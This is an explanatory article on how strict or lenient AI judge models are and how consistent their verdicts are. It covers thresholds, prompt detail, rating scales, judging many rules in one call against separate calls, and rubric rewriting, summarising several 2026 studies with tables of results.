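*OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that check whether AI agents have completed tasks on a computer, reports the share of successful attempts each judge passes and the share of failed attempts it rejects. Most judges are lenient. They pass nearly all the successful attempts but also many of the failed ones, and their most common mistake is accepting an unfinished task. A smaller group, which includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, rejects more failed attempts but also more successful ones.

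### Moving the threshold

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) had open models estimate the probability that a short factual answer was correct, then set the threshold for acceptance themselves. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the answers. To bring this down to 35%, they had to raise the threshold to about 0.98, which meant rejecting "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer the model had given a probability of 0.96. Changing the threshold did not change how the model ranked the answers.

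The same cutoff can be much stricter on some questions than on others. When four judges each accepted 35% of all answers, they accepted 54–92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day states but 13–45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance then used the Qwen judge's verdicts to train Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to answer "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before.

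Most users can only set the threshold in words. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether this works in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They wrote strict and lenient versions of the same safety policy, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Switching to the lenient version changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts of four judges, almost always from unsafe to safe. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of cases, because half the cases in their sample were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. The deliberate change therefore had the larger effect, although Weng and colleagues call the two effects comparable.

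On a rating scale, there is a threshold between each score and the next. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, to separate these thresholds from the judge's general severity:

log(P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the answer, ρ is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ_c is the difficulty of getting from score c to c + 1. If one judge is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4, a judge whose ρ is 0.7 higher is about half as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. In this model, a judge is equally severe on every answer, but the judges in Yue and Vance's experiment were more severe on some answers than on others.

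### Ten models and three levels of detail

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much ordinary design choices affect a judge's strictness. They tested minimal prompts, intermediate ones with some instructions and three or four examples, and long ones with principles and many worked examples.

Two of the tasks involved rating short sentences, written by Grok 4.1, that varied in sentiment or toxicity. People rated them from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. The judges then rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Each combination of ten models, three prompts and four scales counted as a separate judge, making 120 per task. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, a judge's average toxicity score was typically 0.16 points away from the human average. Two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify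 and Perspective, were off by 1.03 and 0.82 points.

In the third task, judges marked the 600 exam answers as correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written these answers to questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and every judge also received the correct answer to each question. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy, which was 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort.

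Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the prompt hardly affected it. But leniency, the share of errors that are false passes, fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Since each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, the reported error counts show what this means for a typical set of 600 answers:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | False passes per 600 | False fails per 600 | Error in the pass rate |
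| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 16.5 | 3.8 | +2.1 points |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 14.1 | 5.2 | +1.5 points |
| Longest | 96.0% | 52.4% | 12.4 | 11.3 | +0.2 points |

The 28.9-point drop in leniency looks large because leniency is a share of only 20 to 24 errors. The pass rate fell by 1.9 points. The longest prompt mostly added false fails, which tripled, while false passes fell by a quarter. Its pass rate was still the closest to the true rate because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out.

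The effect varied greatly between models. These are the numbers of errors in 1,200 verdicts per model and prompt, again calculated from the published totals:

| Judge | False passes, minimal and longest prompt | False fails, minimal and longest prompt | Change in pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19, 22 | 4, 54 | −3.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22, 22 | 9, 56 | −3.9 points |
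| gpt-oss 120b | 16, 4 | 9, 25 | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30, 17 | 6, 21 | −2.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 31, 18 | 7, 18 | −2.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32, 18 | 16, 26 | −2.0 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74, 61 | 2, 2 | −1.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 29, 21 | 6, 8 | −0.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 43, 36 | 5, 6 | −0.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34, 30 | 12, 10 | −0.2 points |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made 97 of the 150 additional false fails, and neither made fewer false passes. The longest prompt slightly reduced total errors for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 without making either judge noticeably stricter.

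Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that detailed prompts make judges stricter, but their longest prompt also contains stricter rules. It tells the judge to fail an answer for one critical error, even if the final result looks plausible, and to check that the reasoning behind a matching result is sound. A judge that fails a correct result for faulty reasoning is following these rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of stricter rules. Long lists of rules can also make a judge more lenient, as the next section explains.

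### When two points matter

A two-point shift in pass rate matters little if one system passes 60% of the time and another 80%. It also matters less when the same judge grades both systems with the same prompt, because both pass rates tend to move in the same direction.

The shift can decide a close comparison between results graded with different prompts. Suppose a shop grades its September replies with a minimal prompt and its October replies with a long one, and the pass rate falls from 88% to 86%. The new prompt could explain the whole decline. A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem. With 600 replies, the margin of error from sampling is about 2.6 points either way, so the shop would have reason not to read much into the difference. With 10,000 replies, the margin is only 0.6 points, so the decline would look convincing even if the replies were no worse.

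Strictness matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are bad, and a judge catches all of them but also fails 2% of the good ones. It fails 396 replies in total, nearly twice the true number, and about half of them are good. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the total, but it still can't tell which of the 396 replies are bad.

### Model choice and the case for short prompts

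The choice of model affected the correct-or-incorrect verdicts more than the prompt did. Leniency differed by an average of 23.2 points between two models and 18.1 points between two prompts. The largest gap was 56.1 points between models and 28.9 points between prompts. On the 47 answers that most divided the judges, changing the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts, and changing the prompt reversed 17.5%.

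Pass rates also differed more between models than between prompts. Averaged over all prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash overstated the pass rate by 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by 0.8, a difference of 6.4 points. Gemini may have been a special case, since another Gemini model wrote the answers and judges sometimes favour output from their own family. Without Gemini, the largest difference between models is 3.3 points, still more than the 1.9 points between the minimal and longest prompts.

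For toxicity ratings, the model mattered less. Changing only the model or only the prompt moved a judge's average error by 0.15 points, while changing the scale moved it by 0.19.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, and advise users to focus on combining two or three models. Their results support this for the tasks they tested. Judges marked answers slightly more accurately with the minimal prompt than with the longest one, and their agreement with people on sentiment was almost identical under all three prompts (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.963 and 0.964). Averaging three different models reduced bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity when the prompts and scales could also differ, and by 28% and 19% when they were the same. A minimal prompt is also cheaper to run, and its author has fewer chances to change the standard by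 accident.

The advice is less convincing for other kinds of grading. Rating the sentiment of a sentence requires no special knowledge, and the judges that marked exam answers could compare them with the correct one. Lin's study of Taiwanese exams showed that marking criteria add very little once the judge has the official answer. If a shop's prompt leaves out the returns policy, its judge lacks knowledge it needs and has no correct answer to compare with.

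Even in this experiment, toxicity ratings improved as the prompts became more detailed. From the minimal to the longest prompt, alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941 and the average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points. The bias of the judges' average scores also fell, from 0.21 to 0.12 points, but much of this drop came from fixing a problem with the −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11.

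### A zero that means "not toxic"

On the −3 to 3 scale, judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, measured on the 1–7 scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff excluded the −3 to 3 scale, the shift was at most 0.29 points.

The likely reason is that zero has two meanings. Adding 4 converts a score on the −3 to 3 scale to the 1 to 7 scale, so 0 becomes 4, which the human raters' instructions define as "moderately toxic". But a judge may give a harmless sentence 0 to mean that it contains no toxicity. If all harmless sentences had received 0, the average would have moved much further, so the judges apparently made this mistake only some of the time. Sentiment did not have the same problem, since it runs from negative through neutral to positive.

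*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found the same effect in a larger comparison. Five models rated 5,000 online comments for toxicity, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning. The study used 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, came with or without negative numbers, and allowed either decimals or only whole numbers. Among the scales that allowed decimals, those with negative numbers put 47–52% of the comments in the top third of the toxicity scale, compared with 12–22% for those without.

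People make similar mistakes. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality being rated, rather than its absence.

Across all three tasks, changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and put roughly 20% of texts in a different third of the scale. This share was 29% to 40% for toxicity, depending on the feature, and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Some of the movement comes from rounding. A judge limited to three whole numbers can give only 0%, 50% or 100% of the range, and if its underlying ratings were spread evenly, rounding alone would move them by an average of 12.5% of the range. Ordinary variation between runs probably also adds to the figures, because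 the comparison doesn't include pairs of runs on the same scale.

Jo and colleagues found that their rubrics, which divided toxicity into dimensions such as insults and threats, made scores no more stable across scales. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, however, the longest prompt, which explained each value on the scale and gave rated examples, greatly reduced the problem with negative numbers. Defining only the bottom of the scale is not always enough, since Jo and colleagues' basic prompt already told the judge to give the lowest score when a comment contained no toxicity. Jo and colleagues recommend avoiding negative numbers for properties that run from absent to strong.

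### Favourite numbers and odd maximums

A scale's maximum score can also change how strict a judge appears. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scales on tasks such as mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers. After conversion to a 0–100 range, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–5 scale. Even common scales gave different averages. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale and 93.3 with a 0–10 scale.

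The largest shifts came from scales with unusual maximums. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have used this round number as its top score, although 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. Few people would use a scale like 6.2 to 7.2, but it shows how a judge's tendency to pick certain numbers can look like strictness.

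When the prompt told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on one set of mathematics problems. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because the judge still has to decide what counts as excellent.

Stronger judges' scores mostly changed less when Kim and colleagues switched from the 0–5 scale to one from 0.74 to 1.48. The switch changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. There were exceptions. For example, fewer scores changed for Qwen3-8B than for the larger Qwen3-32B.

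Kim and colleagues found that, unlike in the toxicity studies, using a scale from −5 to 5 hardly mattered, with average scores within 1.8 points of those on the 0–5 scale. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since negative numbers make sense for answers that can be bad or good, and most of GPT-5-mini's scores were at the top of the range, far from the ambiguous zero.

### No single best scale

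In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the scale on which AI judges agree most with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six datasets on three scales. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation between the average human and average model scores, which here also falls when one group grades more strictly than the other. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

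The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is small and did not hold on every dataset. Agreement was highest with 0–10 on MT-Bench and with 0–100 on a set of sentence pairs rated for similarity. Each dataset contributed only 25 items, so these differences are uncertain. The poor result for 0–10 may also be due to the human raters, who rated every item again on each scale and agreed with each other least on 0–10.

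Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead found that finer scales worked better. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 with the two seven-point scales. But they averaged the human scores over ten or more people, which produced values such as 4.3 that a judge limited to whole numbers can't match. Li and colleagues allowed decimals on all three of their scales, so their 0–5 scale did not have this disadvantage.

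The best number of points also depends on the task. In Jo and colleagues' comparison with human labels, three-point whole-number scales gave the lowest correlations for sentiment. For political leaning, where the labels had only three categories, agreement (measured by macro-F1) on whole-number scales fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21.

The best judge on one scale may not be the best on another. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment task, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best models on the seven-point scales but ranked eighth to tenth out of ten on the 0–100 scale. Anyone choosing between judges should therefore compare them on the scale they will use.

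## Judging many criteria in one prompt

Customised grading prompts tend to get longer over time. A shop might start with three criteria and add another after every complaint, until its judge has to check each reply for twenty things. The shop then has to decide whether to give the judge all twenty criteria in one call or make a separate call for each.

One call is cheaper because the judge reads the material under review only once. Suppose the conversation and the general instructions take up L tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), and each of K criteria takes up r tokens. The judge then reads

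- in one call: L + Kr
- in separate calls: K(L + r)

The difference is (K − 1)L, so separate calls get expensive when the material is long, even if the criteria are short. With a 1,000-token conversation and 20 criteria of 50 tokens each, one call takes 2,000 tokens and separate calls take 21,000. Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of successive prompts, which reduces the difference in price if the conversation comes before the criterion.

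The two methods often give different verdicts. Ideally the verdicts would match, since whether a reply states the right returns period doesn't depend on what else the judge is checking.

### Fifty-seven rules at once

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 57 one-line rules. They simplified the rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Some rules concern style, such as "Be warm", and others concern safety, such as "Do not encourage self-harm".

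Six judges checked an AI's responses in 500 conversations, a third of them from real chat logs and the rest from two collections of difficult or odd cases. Each judge decided whether the response violated the list of rules as a whole and, in separate calls, whether it violated each rule. Judges answered "yes", "unsure" or "no", scored as 1, ½ and 0. Every call was run five times, so each judge made 2,500 calls for the whole list and 142,500 for the individual rules.

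Violating any one rule counts as violating the list, so the verdict on the list should equal the highest of the separate verdicts. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation s if

Y_C(s) ≠ max(Y₁(s), Y₂(s), …, Y_K(s)),

where Y_C is its verdict on the whole list and Y₁ to Y_K are its verdicts on the K rules in separate calls. If 56 separate verdicts are "no" and one is "yes", a consistent judge has to answer "yes" for the list.

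The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40–80% when given all 57. For each judge, 65–79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when they appeared in the full list, and nearly all of these shifts were towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being concise or creative, but the judges also became more lenient about preventing imminent harm and staying within an agreed scope of action.

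In one case, a parent asked for a plain answer on whether melatonin was safe for their 10-year-old. The AI replied that it was generally considered safe for short-term use, gave a dose, and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this violated the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone. With all 57 rules in the prompt, it found no violation. A summary of its reasoning shows that it considered the same rule and noticed that the reply didn't recommend asking a paediatrician, but concluded that there were no "major violations". The prompt's question covered any violation, not just major ones.

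### Where the verdict changes

The inconsistency between judging all 57 rules in one prompt and judging them in separate calls came from different verdicts on single rules, rather than from mistakes in combining the verdicts. Liao and colleagues tested this with a prompt that made the judge write a verdict on every rule before giving the overall one. The overall verdict almost always matched the verdicts in the same response, but it often contradicted the ones from separate calls.

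Liao and colleagues conclude that the surrounding rules change how a judge interprets each rule. The comparison supports this, but the results could also arise because judges check each rule less thoroughly when given 57 at once. Gemma-4-31B's reasoning about the full list averaged 1,600 tokens, or about 28 per rule, while its published reasoning about a single rule can be several hundred words long. When the prompt didn't require a verdict on every rule, Gemma usually examined only the rules it found most suspect.

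### False alarms in separate checks

It is tempting to treat the separate verdicts as correct and the verdict on the full list as too lenient. But separate checks have a problem of their own, because each one is another chance to find a violation that isn't there. If each check wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and the errors are independent, then K checks flag it with probability

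1 − (1 − f)^K.

| Number of rules | f = 0.5% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 57 | 24.9% | 43.6% | 94.6% |

If a judge checks harmless answers against 57 rules one at a time, and is right 99% of the time on each rule, it would wrongly flag about 44% of the answers. If the same judge made no mistakes when given all the rules in one prompt, it would look inconsistent and too lenient, even though the errors came from the separate checks.

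Liao and colleagues tested whether chance errors explain their result by counting a rule as violated only if it was flagged in at least three of the five repeated calls. If f = 1%, this would cut the share of harmless answers flagged after 57 checks through chance false alarms from 44% to less than 0.1%. The inconsistency in their data barely changed, so chance errors are not the main cause.

Repeating a call and taking the majority vote doesn't help when the judge keeps making the same mistake. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, saw this with GPT-OSS-120B, which was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria they tested for coding tasks. Its accuracy on those criteria was 10.5% with a single vote and 0% with a majority vote over nine calls. Judging each criterion in a separate call will therefore give consistently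 wrong verdicts if the judge consistently misreads the criterion when it sees it alone.

Some rules invite this kind of mistake. A judge that sees only "Be concise and conversational" may decide that a long answer to a request for a detailed guide violates it, even though the full list also tells the AI to be thorough and to adapt the length to what the user wants. Courts also read rules together, and Liao and colleagues cite two principles of legal interpretation, that a text should be read as a whole and that its provisions should be made compatible where possible. But they object that legal systems usually settle conflicts between rules openly, for example by ranking federal law above state law, while a judge model may weaken a rule without anyone noticing.

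Context is a weaker explanation for inconsistency on rules that nothing else in the list may override. In another version of the test, the prompt gave each rule's rank from the Model Spec and explained which rules take precedence. Adding this information made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, and had no significant effect on the sixth. The team then counted missed violations only for the 20 highest-ranking rules, while still counting violations that no separate check had found. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

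Even this figure doesn't prove that the judges were too lenient with the full list. With 20 rules, a consistent false-alarm rate of just over 1% per rule would produce it. No people labelled the conversations, so the study shows that the two methods disagree but not which is right more often.

### Tests with known answers

Peng and colleagues measured how accurately judges check one criterion at a time. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 criteria with human labels. For 1,615 of them, the judge checks a research report by an AI agent, and these reports average 7,100 tokens. For the other 843, the judge checks the full record of an agent's coding task, including every tool call and failed attempt, and these records average 49,400 tokens. The study reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work met and its accuracy on criteria that the work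 didn't meet.

Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding tasks, with 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding tasks against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. The human figures may be slightly high because the final labels came from the same annotators' verdicts, with disagreements resolved afterwards. The benchmark is also easier than many real rubrics because the team removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions.

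Even with these scores, a judge can make many errors on a long list. If it wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an agent has met, it will find at least one fault in about 40% of flawless tasks with ten independent criteria. Whether the judges were too strict or too lenient also depended on the model and the type of task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, where it often treated optional steps as requirements, but it tended to accept partial matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive on coding and stricter about facts and formatting in reports.

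Peng and colleagues then gave six judges several criteria per call. On research reports, putting four criteria in a call changed balanced accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding tasks, the losses were much larger:

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Seed 2.0 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | −20.0 | −9.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
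| Three | −25.6 | +6.6 | −11.5 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| Four | −31.3 | −15.4 | −15.7 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| Five | −19.7 | −21.7 | −25.8 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

The figures are changes in points compared with one criterion per call, for five of the six judges. They come from a fifth of the benchmark, and that fifth probably includes only about 30 coding criteria that the agent failed to meet, so single values are unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's gain with three criteria per call is likely to be noise. But all five judges lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. This suggests that separate calls are most useful when the evidence is scattered through a long record, which is also when they cost the most.

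Separate calls also did better on shorter chat answers. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if a response met a particular requirement in the user's instructions. When the judges explained their reasoning, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

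This comparison is biased towards separate calls, however. To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had four models grade each full checklist in a single call and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. Models that examined these criteria one at a time then provided the correct labels. The labels are reasonable, since human annotators agreed with them in 85% of 160 cases. But the gap between separate and single calls would probably be smaller on ordinary checklists.

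Other results are more mixed. Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls helped a lot with checking instructions but had little consistent effect on essay grades. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two methods clearly differed in accuracy in only four combinations of judge and test set.

Grading several criteria together can lower scores as well as raise them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which grading three criteria together raised an answer's score for comprehension from 3 to 4 and lowered its score for factual support from 3 to 2. On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it graded them together or separately. All its verdicts matched on only 36% of conversations, which is about what one would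 expect if each of nine criteria had an independent 11.3% chance of a mismatch (0.887⁹ ≈ 0.34).

The same experiment gives some evidence against trusting separate calls by default. Yu and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on HealthBench with those of GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when grading them together and on 72.9% when grading them separately. Llama-3.1-8B also agreed slightly more often with one call, while two larger Qwen models agreed slightly more often with separate calls. GPT-4.1 is not a human standard, so these figures only show that separate calls don't always increase a judge's agreement with a stronger one.

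### Prompts that require a verdict on every rule

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to go through the list. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts: a plain one, one that asked the judge to consider each rule before answering, and one that required it to write a verdict on each rule. The table shows the share of inconsistent conversations when the prompt included all 57 rules.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Asked to consider each rule | Forced to write each verdict |
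| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Compared with the plain prompt, forcing a written verdict helped Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, made Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku worse, and made no difference for Gemma. The milder request looks safer because it significantly reduced inconsistency for three judges and didn't significantly increase it for any. Neither prompt solves the problem, since even the lowest figure in the table is 38.2%.

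### Training the judge

Liao and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-31B by rewarding it when its verdict on the full list matched its earlier verdicts from separate calls. On conversations it had not seen in training, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the full list but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules. Gemma's reasoning about the list grew from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens on average, and it examined each rule in more depth.

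This method treats the separate verdicts as the target, so the judge also learns to reproduce their false alarms. Liao and colleagues point out that one could instead train the separate verdicts to match those on the full list. In their results, training made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but afterwards it answered "yes" for the full list almost every time. High consistency can therefore mean little on its own, because when at least one of 57 separate checks nearly always finds a violation, a judge can score well by always answering "yes" for the full list.

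Yu and colleagues used a different method to train judges towards their separate verdicts and had a similar problem with the same model, Qwen3-8B. After training, three of their four judges agreed slightly more often with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench when grading all criteria together. Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 77.3% to 73.1%, even though its joint verdicts matched its separate ones more often than before.

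### Rewriting the rules

The last remedy changes the list of rules rather than the judge. In RuleForge, one AI agent rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous, while another looks for cases that are still unclear. Liao and colleagues ran the system ten times and tested the two most promising lists on 500 new conversations, with Gemma as the judge. Gemma's judgments became consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations, and became inconsistent on 4.0%.

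One of the simple edits changed "Be creative" to a rule to be original when the request calls for imagination. A judge given only this rule has less reason to mark down a plain answer to a factual question. Both lists also gained rules about which other rules take precedence.

A person has to check the result, as one of those additions shows. It ranks the user's explicit instructions above the safety and legal rules when they conflict, whereas under the Model Spec, users can't override the highest-ranking rules. The researchers consider both lists valid readings of their simplified version, which had no ranking, and stress that the choice belongs to whoever writes the rules. Still, a company that adopted this list would change its safety policy as well as make its judge more consistent.

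A shop can make the same kinds of edits by hand, by stating when each criterion applies and which one takes priority when two conflict. It can also reserve separate calls for the few criteria where a missed failure would do serious damage, such as promising a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Three separate checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag only about 3% of good replies. To find out which method to trust for a criterion, the shop could run both on a few hundred replies and have a supervisor grade the ones where they disagree.

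## When judges agree with each other but not with people

Comparing the verdicts of several AI judges costs far less than hiring people to grade. This makes the following argument tempting:

1. Judges disagree most where a rubric has more than one reasonable reading.
2. Rewriting those parts makes the judges agree more.
3. When judges agree more, their grades are better, meaning closer to those of careful human graders.

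If all three steps hold, anyone can improve a rubric without collecting human grades. The first two are plausible, but the third does not follow from them.

Suppose a shop's rubric requires that the customer know what to do next, and a reply tells the customer to wait for an email. Three of five judges pass it and two fail it, so 4 of the 10 pairs of judges agree. The shop then rewrites the criterion to require that a reply name an action the customer can take. All five judges now fail the reply, so all 10 pairs agree. But if the shop's supervisor thinks waiting for an email is fine, the number of judges who agree with the supervisor has dropped from three to none. If the shop had instead rewritten the criterion to accept waiting, all five judges would have agreed with each other and with the supervisor.

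High agreement across a set of replies can't rule out a problem with the judges. Two judges that each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of replies will agree with each other on 60% of them if they never make the same mistake, 68% if their mistakes are independent, and 100% if their mistakes are identical. Low agreement does reveal a problem. If two judges disagree on 40% of replies, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 20%.

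### Rewriting the disputed clauses

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested the argument on three datasets that already had human grades. The first had 400 news summaries, which experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The second had 1,000 items from HealthBench, where physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The third had 360 conversational replies, rated for six qualities. The human annotators' guidelines served as the original rubrics. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

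The procedure had five steps:

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split the guidelines for the summaries and conversations into clauses. With HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, this made 75 clauses.
2. On about a fifth of the data, each judge gave a verdict on every clause and a short reason.
3. For each quality, a fixed rule picked the clauses on which the most pairs of judges disagreed, up to five and never more than half of the list.
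4. The editor rewrote these clauses after seeing the texts that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where it could, it attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
5. The judges graded the rest of the data with the original and the edited rubrics.

Han and Kim did not use human grades until the final comparison. They also built a control rubric, for which the same editor rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from those the rule had not picked. The other version also had 23 rewritten clauses. Before the test, they decided to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha between the judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

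| Dataset | Agreement between judges, compared with original | Agreement between judges, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Conversations | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable. Only the two changes in judge agreement on news summaries met the criteria for an effect. None of the changes in agreement with people was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

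The choice of which clauses to rewrite mattered for the news summaries. Alpha was 0.577 with the original guidelines and 0.646 with the targeted edits, but 0.572 with the control rubric, although the control had examples for more clauses (16 against 12). Without the control, the rise of 0.069 might have had nothing to do with disagreement, because the explanations and examples added in rewriting could bring judges together wherever they appear in a rubric. The first two steps of the argument therefore hold for the news summaries.

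The results there don't support the third step. Kendall's tau with the experts' ratings was 0.501 with the original guidelines, 0.494 with the targeted edits and 0.516 with the control. The overall change from the original guidelines to the targeted edits was −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement is still possible. Presenting the guidelines as a list of clauses lowered tau to 0.480 before any rewriting, and the targeted edits then raised it to 0.494. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

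The other two datasets provide less evidence for or against the argument, because the edits barely changed how much the judges agreed. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, so even an effect as large as the one on news summaries would have moved the overall figure by only about 0.01. The judges already agreed well on several qualities of the conversations before the edits.

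Three of the judges belong to the same family as the editor, which might make the editor's wording clearer to them than to other judges. However, the edits also raised agreement on news summaries among the three small judges from different developers, from a weighted kappa of 0.578 to 0.654.

According to Han and Kim, the result occurred because the editor had evidence that judges read a clause in two ways, but no evidence of which reading the annotators had used. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a few human grades or the annotators' instructions to decide what each clause should mean.

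Comparing judges with each other can't reveal errors they all share. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer made up entirely of requests for more information, so comparing only their verdicts would have missed the error. Haiku passed the answer even though its explanation correctly stated that the answer failed.

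### What a panel of judges has in common

Interpreting agreement between judges also requires knowing how closely judges agree with people and how closely people agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated the answers, and the table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

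| Property | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
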